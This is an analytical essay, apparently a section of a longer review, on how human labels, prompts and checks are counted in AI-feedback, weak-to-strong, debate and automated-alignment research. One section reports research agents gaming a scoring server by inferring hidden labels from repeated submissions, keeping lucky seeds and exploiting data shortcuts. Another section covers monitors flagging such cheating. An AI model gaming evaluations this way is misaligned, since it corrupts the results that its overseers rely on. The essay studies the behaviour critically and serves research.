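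Human labels helped, mainly against false positives. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers added model labels without correcting them. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20 per cent. Statistical corrections related to the one above also reduced false positives, in one case to the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using the human labels to choose the best model for each hypothesis cut the risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

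The comparison somewhat favours human labels. Baumann and colleagues removed items on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as correct. The 100 or 1,000 human labels were sampled from these, so none could count as wrong, and a sample could make up as much as 70 per cent of a smaller dataset. Newly hired annotators would do worse. Baumann and colleagues also acknowledge that strong models' labels can reduce the risk when a researcher can afford only a handful of human ones.

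### Criteria that change during grading

The nine software practitioners studied in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that they didn't know what they wanted before they started labelling, although all these checks assume that people do. Each had up to 40 minutes to build automatic tests for a model that picked out well-known people and organizations from tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, had the user mark outputs as good or bad, and kept the tests that best matched those marks.

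The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to add new criteria, reinterpret old ones, and in several cases change grades they had already given. One participant who graded before choosing criteria found rules that weren't in the model's instructions. Another, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing outputs. The study had only nine participants, working mostly on one task, so it can't show how common the problem is, but Bai and colleagues similarly rewrote the principles after reading their assistant's answers.

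A little human judgment about criteria can help automatic tests catch more bad outputs. In a separate experiment, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with an automatic tool on product descriptions written by a model. The automatic tool produced nine tests that together caught 49 per cent of the bad descriptions. EvalGen used criteria that a person had approved and 16 graded examples, and its four tests caught 73 per cent. But both sets wrongly rejected 39 per cent of the good descriptions, and on a medical task each tool caught only 33 per cent of the bad outputs.

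Criteria drift is a problem for prediction-powered inference. If a rater becomes stricter halfway through 200 items, the average human-minus-judge difference mixes two standards and doesn't accurately describe either one. Raters can settle the criteria on a pilot batch first and then label a new sample, but a count of only the final sample would omit the human work of labeling the pilot. Written criteria don't remove the problem either. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* points out that two annotators may interpret the same rubric differently, and that people are bad at reducing a long response and a complex rubric to one number.

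Revising a judge's rubric can make the judge less accurate in ways that standard benchmarks miss. *When Rubrics Backfire* examined edits that looked like natural refinements and left the judge's benchmark scores intact. Some of them cut its accuracy by as much as 27.9 per cent in the area where developers meant to use it. A developer who revises a rubric therefore needs new human labels from that area to check the judge.

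Some developers try to do the human work once and reuse it. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a system in which experts write everything an automated test of AI agents needs: subject background, traps for the agent, personas for several judge models, scoring guidelines, rules for auditing the agent's actions, and instructions for when something goes wrong. The system then ran 470 trials, totaling 23,500 agent turns, without a person reviewing each one. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software runs the tests.

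This is a sensible way to use experts' time, since most of their work goes into the setup and little into each test. Criteria drift suggests that they will have to return to the setup after reading some of the results, at least for the judges' subjective scores. Drift is less of a problem for other checks. If an agent claims to have updated a customer's record, for example, a program can check the log for the update.

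## Human inputs in scalable oversight experiments

Scalable oversight is for work that a program can't check against a log, as it can when an agent claims to have updated a record. Researchers therefore have nothing to score an oversight method against on the tasks they care about most. They usually choose tasks whose answers they know and hide those answers from whoever plays the overseer. A small model may stand in for people supervising a much more capable system, or a judge may have to answer questions about a story without reading it.

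Scoring oversight methods against known answers is reasonable, and it is hard to think of another way to measure progress. But if researchers score 40 versions of a method and keep the best, they have used the known answers as selection labels. Someone facing a task without known answers couldn't have made the same choice. The chosen version may still work on such a task, but researchers have to show this on data they didn't use to choose it.

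### Weak-to-strong training

The best-known experiment of this kind, OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), used small models to supervise large ones. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, on which it made many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on these weak labels. They hoped that the larger model, which already knew a good deal about the task from pretraining, would learn the intended task without copying the small model's mistakes. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels to set a ceiling on its performance.

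Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance to the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the small model is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent. The student has closed 15 points of the 20-point gap between the other two, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A student no better than the small model that supervised it scores 0. Later work, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same formula.

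Measuring all three accuracies requires known answers, and so does training the ceiling model. PGR magnifies small errors when the gap is narrow. A one-point error in accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.2 when the gap is 5 points.

Burns and colleagues tried this on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the human preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models. On the language tasks, with the weakest supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, plain training on weak labels gave a median PGR of about 0.25. Adding a term to the training objective that encourages the student to keep its own confident predictions when they conflict with the weak labels raised this to nearly 0.8. On the preference data, plain training usually recovered about a tenth of the gap.

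Burns and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they evaluated against correct answers "many times while iterating on methods". They tuned settings only on the smaller models and on 8 of the 22 language datasets, holding out GPT-4 and the other datasets, which is a decent safeguard. The median of 0.8 comes from a student they had not tuned on, but it includes the 8 datasets they had tuned on.

Burns and colleagues also used correct answers to decide when to stop training. When the gap between the two models is large, the student often improves at first and then gets worse as it learns to imitate its supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best point, as measured by the correct answers, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference data. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points over training to the end and by 10 points over stopping based on the weak labels, which the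 main language experiments did and which requires no correct answers. Burns and colleagues call stopping based on correct answers "cheating" and say it isn't a valid method. They report it to show how much a legitimate stopping rule might gain.

However, one of their more encouraging figures does depend on this stopping rule. On the preference data, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4 when they combined the rule with an extra round of training on the text of the conversations. The extra training alone added 0.1 to 0.2. Anyone who quotes 0.3 to 0.4 as what weak supervision can achieve is including help from the stopping rule that no one would have on a truly unsupervisable task.

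Stopping time may matter even more than it appears to from these numbers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, for a simplified network with abundant data, a student can beat its supervisor if training stops early enough. In the paper's experiments, the student's accuracy often fell to about the supervisor's level or below it when training continued.

The confidence term also depends, less obviously, on knowledge of the answers. The researchers had balanced their datasets so that about half the correct labels were "yes", and they set the term's threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". They note that this assumes something about the labels, and that on unbalanced data one would have to estimate the proportion from the weak supervisor. Setting the threshold this way made little difference for most datasets but a significant one for a few.

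The choice of supervisor is also a human input. Large language models are bad at copying the mistakes of small ones, but a future system trained on human writing might be very good at predicting human mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by writing the weak label into each question, which made it trivial to copy. Performance gap recovered (PGR) with the confidence term fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

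### Nine agents and a scoring server

In 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt by Wen, Qiu and colleagues to automate the search for weak-to-strong methods. Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, including computing, or $22 an hour.

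The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and decided what to try next without people directing them. People had still supplied a good deal:

| Human input | What it consisted of |
|---|---|
| Problem and metric | weak-to-strong training, scored by PGR |
| Models | a pair with a clear gap in ability, small enough to train in under two hours |
| Data | three sets of tasks, from which the researchers removed the giveaway patterns they could find |
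| Starting directions | a different and deliberately vague one for each agent |
| Baselines | working code for the methods people had tuned |
| Feedback | a server that returned a PGR score for any number of submissions |
| Checking | spotting and disqualifying methods that cheated |

Some of these inputs were tiny but had a large effect. A starting direction was a suggestion such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without separate directions soon settled on similar ideas and ended at almost triple the human score, which puts them somewhat below 0.7. Giving each of the nine agents a hint therefore raised PGR by nearly 0.3. The researchers had also learned from many development runs that prescribing a fixed workflow made the agents perform worse, and the final design reflects that.

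Wen and colleagues report the two human researchers' score on the same held-out test data, but not how many times the researchers scored versions against it while tuning, or whether they used the server at all, so it is unclear whether they got the same feedback as the agents. The researchers had built the test, so they could presumably have scored as often as they liked. The larger differences were in the methods available and the time spent. The researchers were tuning four published methods, while the agents could invent new ones, combine them and read one another's results. The two researchers worked eight-hour days for a week, a total of 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800.

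The human and agent work differed less in cost than in hours. Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour in its follow-up study, and at that rate 112 hours comes to $16,800, excluding computing costs. On these assumptions, the people and the agents cost about the same, and the agents got much further. The experiment doesn't show how far two people would have got with 800 hours and permission to try anything.

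### What the agents did with the scores

The server never showed the agents the correct labels, but they could infer labels from the scores it returned. An agent could submit its predictions, change one answer from A to B and submit again. If the PGR went up, B was right. The agents discovered this method themselves and used it to extract the answers to the five test questions they were least sure of.

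Another trick was to train a method many times with different random seeds, keep the luckiest model and use it to train the next generation. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, accuracy is about 75 per cent and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points. The standard error of the accuracy is then 1.4 points, or 0.07 of PGR. If 100 equally good models had independent errors, the highest score would overstate that model's PGR by about 0.17. An error that large matters when methods are close, but it can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

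On the mathematics tasks, an agent ignored the weak supervisor after noticing that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them, since some models were right more often. None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and when they patched one, the agents found others.

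Wen and colleagues concede that with unlimited submissions their test set is "essentially" a validation set. The labels behind the server therefore belong in the total, under the rule that validation data should count as training data, and the fair comparison would be a model trained directly on those labels. Such a model might come close to the ceiling, where PGR is 1 by definition.

The researchers can fairly reply that they chose the problem because it has one objective measure of success, and they acknowledge that most alignment problems don't. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very severe, around ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their attempts and cheated in the same ways. Anthropic adds that the cheating entries don't invalidate the result, because the researchers detected and disqualified them. On this view, the real safeguard is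 to test the winning idea on data the agents never optimized against.

The researchers tested two of the best ideas on new tasks in mathematics and coding. The stronger one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human-tuned score on coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding, apparently because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are poor for code. The researchers allowed themselves to adjust settings for the new tasks, but not the methods, and these adjustments may also have used known answers. Even so, memorized test labels are unlikely to explain a PGR of 0.94 on a different subject, so the stronger idea was a real discovery about these two models.

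It is probably no more than that. The team also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies the tested method as a different one, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested on the production system. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the larger model's preferences too crudely, by asking for a one-letter answer. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were found on.

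### A harder test to game

The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), has a more careful design. The agents' task was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattering agreement with the user, in small models. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks for each behaviour, but never the questions. They didn't know that a further benchmark existed, and the operating system blocked access to that benchmark's data. A second model read each method's code before the agents could run it.

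The best methods outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. For later tests, the researchers used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so from then on they rightly treated it as validation data and used a separate set of simulated conversations as the final test.

The team also hired 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, and gave them up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that people worked on. The team implemented and ran the researchers' ideas without ever showing them a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model hadn't lost other abilities. A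 second attempt might have fixed this.

Chen and colleagues therefore decline to call this a direct comparison. They interpret it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine the results. They estimate that running the model costs about $4 an hour per agent. At that rate, five agents searching for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, but this excludes the cost of the computers that trained the small models.

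In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65 per cent on an alignment audit, against 72 per cent for the released model. Published pipelines have used hundreds of thousands of preference pairs or more, but this comparison may overstate the saving in labels. The early version had already been through some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had tested over 50 solutions against the audit to find the one that needed 2,400 examples. The audit covered only the ten behaviours Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and Chen and colleagues caution that the finding doesn't apply to alignment overall.

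Their monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent) for cheating, mostly because agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Such monitoring is easier when a benchmark defines success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research where success has no such definition. It warns that agents, even those that aren't trying to deceive anyone, are likely to produce compelling work with systematic errors that people will find harder to spot than errors in human research. Checking this work therefore still takes human effort.

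### Labels from the model itself

Another approach drops the weak supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a method called internal coherence maximization, which asks a pretrained model to label a whole dataset in the way that makes most sense to it. It searches for labels that score well on two counts:

- **Mutual predictability.** Hide one label, show the model all the others, and see how confidently it predicts the hidden one. Add this up over the dataset.
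- **Consistency.** Subtract a penalty for contradictions, such as calling response A better than B and also B better than A.

The search begins with a few random labels, usually eight. It then labels one example at a time and revises earlier labels that no longer fit. If the examples are claims about which of two acts is more harmless, labelling honesty above lying makes it easier to predict that writing correct code ranks above hacking the tests. The consistency rule is a small human contribution, but without it the search nearly always gave every example the same label on one of the datasets.

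In one test, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, and its answers were checked against the bloggers' self-reported gender. Models trained on their own labels were right 80 per cent of the time, the same as models trained on the correct answers. Five annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 pairs. The standard error is only about 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to sampling error. This is a good example of a task where training on human labels would hold a model back.

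The method uses little human input, and most of it is clean. The researchers adjusted its main setting by watching how fast the search ran, without looking at a validation set, which is unusually disciplined. Their first results seemed too good to trust, so they repeated the experiment with a copy of the data that contained no labels.

They also trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs labelled by the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4, and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant did as well as one trained with production-grade human labels, though it was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The production reward model for Claude Opus 4 scored both assistants. The training used no new human labels, but the finding that the assistants were equally good on average depends on whatever human judgment went into the model that scored them.

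A deliberately impossible task shows where human input is still needed. The researchers pretended to prefer poems about the sun, counting a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and its labels were no more accurate than chance. Mentioning the sun has nothing to do with a poem's quality, so the concept was not salient, meaning that the model wouldn't readily arrive at it by itself. A sentence stating the preference would presumably have fixed this, but that sentence is a specification, and someone would have to know that it was needed. The researchers expect people to keep writing principles for such methods and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

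### When something else is more salient than the truth

Failures on real tasks may be less obvious than with the sun poems, if the model finds a coherent pattern that isn't the one people wanted. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to provoke this kind of failure. They tested several methods that use no labels for the target task, and others that train on an easy labelled task in the hope that the model will generalize to the target task. They replaced internal coherence maximization with a procedure that needs much less compute and that earlier work had found to produce labels of similar accuracy, so their results are indirect evidence about the original method.

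In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt included a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2. Another test used public statements that each had a factual rating and a political leaning. Nearly every method sorted the statements by politics, even when the prompt was about accuracy.

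The researchers also changed the balance of the data. They measured how well methods ranked safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, as they might well be in practice, only one method passed 0.75. It was trained on an easy labelled task and reached 0.87 with the larger of two models. The confidence term used by Burns and colleagues assumes balanced data, an assumption that would be badly wrong here.

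Finally, they mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. Methods that did well on the mathematics were about as confident on the opinions.

The results may overstate how well some of the methods work, because a few of the "unsupervised" ones used labels. One family of methods trains a probe, a simple formula that splits statements into two groups based on a model's internal activity. Training doesn't determine which group is the true one, so Canavan and colleagues followed earlier practice and chose the option that better matched the correct answers. They also used known answers to choose which layer of the model to read.

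Choosing a probe's direction takes one bit of information, but the wrong choice turns 80 per cent accuracy into 20 per cent. There are ways to choose without the answers. One of the methods that Anthropic's agents found uses the same kind of probe and picks the direction that agrees with the weak supervisor on most examples, which works as long as the supervisor is right more often than not.

Canavan and colleagues worry most that a method could fail without anyone noticing. Their datasets have known answers, so anyone can see when a method has sorted by politics. On a task with no known answers, the same method would return labels that were coherent, confident and wrong. Their study leaves out several methods, including any that fine-tune the model, and they admit that some of the datasets are artificial. But it shows that success on standard benchmarks is weak evidence that these methods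 will work on the tasks they are meant for.

### What a debate has to beat

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. The idea is that a lie is easier to expose when the opposing model has a reason to do so. Researchers score the judge's decisions against known answers, so the result depends on those answers.

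One common baseline is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Write q for the share of questions on which the adviser argues for the wrong answer, a for the judge's accuracy when the adviser is right, and b for the judge's accuracy when the adviser is wrong. The judge's overall accuracy is then

(1 − q) · a + q · b

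Suppose a judge in consultancy is right 90 per cent of the time when the adviser argues for the correct answer and 50 per cent of the time when it argues for the wrong one. If the adviser argues for each equally often, consultancy gives 70 per cent accuracy, and a debate that gives 78 per cent wins by 8 points. If the adviser argues for the wrong answer only a tenth of the time, consultancy gives 86 per cent and the same debate loses by 8 points. An even split makes sense for studying an adviser that may be lying, but much less sense for testing whether debate beats simply asking a model that is usually right.

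In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that the models could read but the judges could not. Debate raised accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent for model judges and from 60 to 88 per cent for human judges, compared with answering without help. These gains are large, but the researchers created the knowledge gap themselves by withholding the story, and a judge with neither the story nor an adviser is an easy baseline to beat.

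Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks and baselines in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When answers to defend were assigned at random, debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, on every task. Its advantage over a judge answering directly depended heavily on access to information. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed on other tasks. When the models could choose which answer to argue for, wrong answers still convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy, so debate's advantage over consultancy doesn't depend entirely on forcing the adviser to argue for wrong answers.

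A more recent experiment used people with strong opinions as judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that debate improved judgments of claims about COVID-19 by about 10 points more than consultancy with a single adviser did. This is useful evidence that debate can help people who already have a view, though the baseline was again consultancy.

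Tuning the debaters also affects how accurate judges are. Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without using correct answers, and the judges became more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters through self-play and also saw judges improve, but they saw no such benefit from training lone advisers to persuade. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters helped only modestly when judges had no special training. A judge trained on past debates might do better, but someone would already have to know the right answers to those debates.

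## How to count human effort in a comparison

The answers to past debates, a page of principles and a week of tuning all take human effort, but nobody can add them up as they stand. Money is the usual common unit. Whether people or a model do the labelling, the cost of a labelled dataset is roughly

total = setup + N · c + s · N · r + upkeep

Here N is the number of items, c the effort of labelling one, s the share of items that people review afterwards, and r the effort of reviewing one. Setup and upkeep don't depend on the number of items. Setup is the work people do once per pipeline, such as writing prompts or guidelines and collecting selection labels. Upkeep is work that recurs over time, such as revising a prompt when the judge model changes.

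Let F be setup plus upkeep and v the cost per item including review, with A for AI labelling and H for human labelling. AI labelling is cheaper when

F_A + N · v_A < F_H + N · v_H

which rearranges to

N > (F_A − F_H) / (v_H − v_A)

The right-hand side is the break-even number of items, which exists only if v_H is larger than v_A. If an AI label and the checking it needs take as much human effort as a human label, no amount of labelling will make up for a setup that takes more effort.

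Bousetouane gives almost the same formula for testing AI agents, counting the experts' preparation as setup. That version leaves out upkeep, which makes automation appear to save more human effort than it does, and leaves out setup for the human reviewers, which makes it appear to save less.

*From Efficiency to Sufficiency* (Gui, 2026) develops a similar model for computer scoring of student essays and recommends reporting fixed and variable costs separately. A single cost per essay doesn't show how many essays the fixed cost was spread over. In Gui's illustration, one system needs $6,000 of human-scored training essays and then costs 11 cents per essay, while another needs $24,000 and then costs 7.5 cents. At 100,000 essays, the first costs 17 cents per essay in total and the second 31.5 cents. The second becomes cheaper at about 514,000 essays.

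### Adding setup to a published price

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI preference label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67, and concluded that AI labelling was over ten times cheaper. The AI figure is GPT-4's list price for two runs, each with an 830-token prompt and 61 tokens of written reasoning, although a different model made the labels in their study. The human figure is Google Cloud's rate for classifying text, applied to a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. They state that the estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labelling.

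Some of the setup can be priced from their own figures. Choosing the judge model's prompt took 3,000 to 4,000 human labels per task, and 3,500 labels at $0.67 come to $2,345. The hours have to be assumed. Suppose prompt work takes 80 hours on the AI side, writing guidelines and training annotators takes 40 hours on the human side, and both cost $100 an hour. Without review or upkeep, the totals are

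AI labels: $2,345 + $8,000 + $0.06 · N

human labels: $4,000 + $0.67 · N

AI labelling breaks even at about 10,400 labels (6,345 / 0.61). At 92,000 labels, the size of the summarization dataset, the AI side costs $15,865 and the human side $65,640. AI labelling then saves nearly $50,000 and is about 4 times cheaper, compared with 11 times on the price per label alone.

The result depends heavily on the assumed hours:

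| Prompt work | Guideline work | Break-even, in labels | How many times cheaper AI is at 92,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 40 hours | 570 | 6.7 |
| 40 hours | 40 hours | 3,800 | 5.5 |
| 80 hours | 40 hours | 10,400 | 4.1 |
| 80 hours | none | 17,000 | 3.9 |
| 320 hours | 40 hours | 49,700 | 1.6 |

At 92,000 labels, human labelling is cheaper only if prompt work takes more than about 578 hours, or 14 full-time weeks. The finding that human labelling costs more is therefore fairly safe for a dataset this large, but the size of the saving is less certain.

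Eighty hours may be too many. *The Prompt Report* (2024) documents an experienced prompt engineer who spent about 20 hours, over 47 recorded steps, trying to get a model to recognize one sign of suicidal crisis in forum posts, with 121 labelled posts to work from. The final prompt still missed most of the posts that showed the sign, so a team that needed a reliable judge would have had to keep working.

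Setup matters more as AI labels get cheaper. If the price of an AI label falls to 0.6 cents, it is 112 times cheaper than a human one, but the whole project is only 6 times cheaper, because setup makes up 95 per cent of the AI side's cost. Even if AI labels were free, the project would be only 6.3 times cheaper. At $1 per human label and 1 cent per AI label, which are close to Lambert's estimates for 2026, each AI label is 100 times cheaper and the project is 7.7 times cheaper.

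On small datasets, setup costs can use up the entire saving. *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) puts the cost of labelling 3,598 items at $24 to $51 with GPT-4, and at $389 with one human annotator paid the US minimum wage. The calculation leaves out the cost of setup. If prompt writing costs $100 an hour, the saving would pay for less than four hours of it. If the comparison were with three annotators per item, a common arrangement, the saving would pay for about 11 hours.

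A price per label also omits the cost of review. If people check one AI label in twenty at $0.67 each, they add an average of 3.4 cents per label. That is more than half of what Lee and colleagues' AI labels originally cost and several times what a label costs now. Better prompts can reduce the cost of review. In *Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for Rare Linguistic Phenomena* (2024), a model picked out candidate sentences for people to check, and longer, more careful prompts gave them fewer wrong candidates. The simplest prompt was the most economical when human checking cost a tenth of a cent, the twelfth version when it cost 20 cents, and the eighteenth when it cost $2. A team with expensive reviewers should therefore spend more on developing its prompts.

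Costs that both sides share also affect the ratio between them. If each side also pays $10,000 to have people evaluate the finished models, the break-even point and the dollar saving stay the same, but AI labelling goes from 4.1 times cheaper to 2.9 times cheaper. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which shared costs it includes.

### The share automated and the work saved

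The formula treats all items as equally hard, but people usually keep the hard ones. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using an imaginary organization where 140 full-time staff review proposals to buy, connect or build software. People keep 23 per cent of the cases and software takes the rest. The cases people keep used to take twice as long as average, so they made up 47 per cent of the original work.

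Canale then holds this division of cases fixed and varies everything else:

| Time on the cases people keep | Human checks on the other cases, as a share of an average case's original time | Extra correction per case | Monthly support for each of nine review groups | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half as long as before | 10% | none | none | 43.52 |
| unchanged | 10% | none | 120 hours | 85.32 |
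| unchanged | 10% | half an hour | 120 hours | 89.07 |
| 50% longer | 35% | 2 hours | 240 hours | 168.92 |

Software handles 77 per cent of the cases in every row, yet the organization needs 69 per cent fewer staff in the first row and 21 per cent more in the last. The inputs are invented, so the results aren't predictions for any real organization, but they show that the share of cases automated doesn't determine how much work is saved, or whether any is.

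Low volume can produce the same reversal. In another of Canale's examples, a type of review that comes up five times a month takes 120 hours of human work a month. Automation cuts that to 108 hours but adds 66 hours of monthly support, so the total rises to 174. With 95 reviews a month and the same 66 hours of support, automation saves 7 per cent.

The difference between the number of cases and the amount of work also affects claims about preference labels. In Xu and colleagues' method for targeting human labels, people label 6 to 7 per cent of the pairs, and the method chooses doubtful ones for them. If doubtful pairs take twice as long as average, this labelling would take 12 to 14 per cent of the time needed to label every pair. That would still be a large saving, but the human effort would be twice the share that counting labels gives.

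The share of cases that people need to review also has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from a model's accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues found that two agents with almost equal accuracy needed quite different amounts of review. They chose the policy that required the least review while meeting a reliability target on one set of cases, then froze it and tested it on others. This is a sound way to estimate how much review a system needs, but it requires cases with known answers.

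### A human-input account

A total in dollars is convenient but doesn't show who did what. A human-input account lists every human contribution to a result, with its amount and purpose. A comparison also needs a column showing whether the baseline received the same input. Here is an account of Lee and colleagues' summarization experiment, where the baseline is the model trained with human feedback.

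| Contribution | Who made it | Amount | Purpose | Did the baseline receive the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with summaries | Reddit users | 123,000 | fine-tuning and training prompts | yes |
| Preference labels | people labelling for OpenAI | 92,000 | training the reward model | only the baseline trained on them |
| Selection labels | people labelling for OpenAI | 3,000 to 4,000 | choosing the judge model's prompt | it had these labels for training |
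| Judge prompts | researchers | 11 versions | telling the judge what to prefer | OpenAI's labellers had their own instructions |
| Worked examples | researchers | up to 8 per prompt, hand-picked | guiding the judge | no |
| Instruction tuning of the judge | Google and others | unknown | making the judge usable | no |
| Held-out preference labels | people labelling for OpenAI | one test set | choosing the reward model's starting point | yes |
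| Reading outputs | researchers | about a dozen examples | choosing the final checkpoint | yes |
| Ratings of finished models | three raters per item | about 18,000 over three tasks | measuring success | yes |

The AI side had some prompt writing and a well-trained judge, which the baseline lacked, but the baseline had more than twenty times as many human labels. How much of the judge's instruction tuning to count as effort in this experiment depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer, and the same is true of any labels collected earlier.

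The break-even number is most sensitive to the time spent on prompts and worked examples, but the paper reports the number of versions, not the hours. Some of that work is easy to overlook. Worked examples turned out not to help with summarization, so the researchers ran ten more trials, each with a different randomly chosen example, to check that they hadn't just picked bad ones. The final prompt contains no examples, so a reader who saw only that prompt wouldn't know about these trials.

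### Equal labels, equal hours or equal money

An account describes what each side received. Researchers can go further and give both sides the same amount, but they have to choose what to equalize. With the assumptions above (3,500 selection labels, 80 hours of prompt work, 40 hours of guideline work, 92,000 AI labels at 6 cents) and three minutes per human label, the choice determines how many human labels the baseline gets:

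| What both sides get | Human labels for the baseline | Claim that a win for AI feedback would support |
|---|---|---|
| the same number of human labels | 3,500 | it makes better use of human labels |
| the same human hours | 4,300 | it makes better use of people's time |
| the same money | 17,700 | it is better value at current prices |

Perez and colleagues' rule about validation data amounts to an equal-label test, which is the easiest kind to run. But such a test ignores prompt writing and treats all labels alike. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) shows why that can mislead. Annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds if they also marked particular passages. The marked passages yielded 10.4 training pairs per comparison instead of one. A test with equal numbers of pairs would therefore give the method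 without marking nearly ten times as much human time.

*ER-Test* (2022) uses an equal-hour test to compare two uses of annotators' time, labeling the sentiment of a text and marking the words that justify the label. The researchers timed crowdworkers on 200 texts, then calculated how many texts each kind of annotation would cover in periods from 10 minutes to 48 hours. They calculated that 48 hours would produce 1,229 plain labels. Timing a small sample avoids having to time the full 48 hours of work, but it assumes that people keep up the same pace.

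The equal-money test gives the baseline by far the most labels in this example, for two reasons. First, it counts the $5,520 the AI side spends on computing, which an equal-hour test ignores. Second, labelling at $0.67 for three minutes costs $13.40 an hour, so the $100 spent on an hour of prompt work would buy more than seven hours of labelling. If the baseline's budget matched only the price of the AI labels, with no setup on either side, the baseline would get 8,200 labels.

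Results of equal-money tests go out of date quickly. If AI labels cost 0.6 cents each, the same calculation gives the baseline 10,300 labels. A result based on hours lasts longer, because people's reading speed changes little from year to year.

None of the three tests holds the quality of the result constant, although that is what most developers care about. Gui would rule out every system that isn't good enough for its purpose, then choose the cheapest of the rest. For AI feedback, this means measuring how many human labels and how many AI labels it takes to reach a given win rate. Lee and colleagues used the full dataset on both sides, so nobody knows whether 92,000 human labels were necessary. If 20,000 of either kind had been enough, the costs would be $17,400 with human labels and $11,545 with AI labels, making AI labelling 1.5 times cheaper. Measuring this would take several training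 runs per method, which is probably why researchers seldom do it.

All of these tests measure labour or its price, so a method can outperform the alternatives on all of them and still leave nobody able to correct the system.

### Unlogged hours, scarce experts and blurred boundaries

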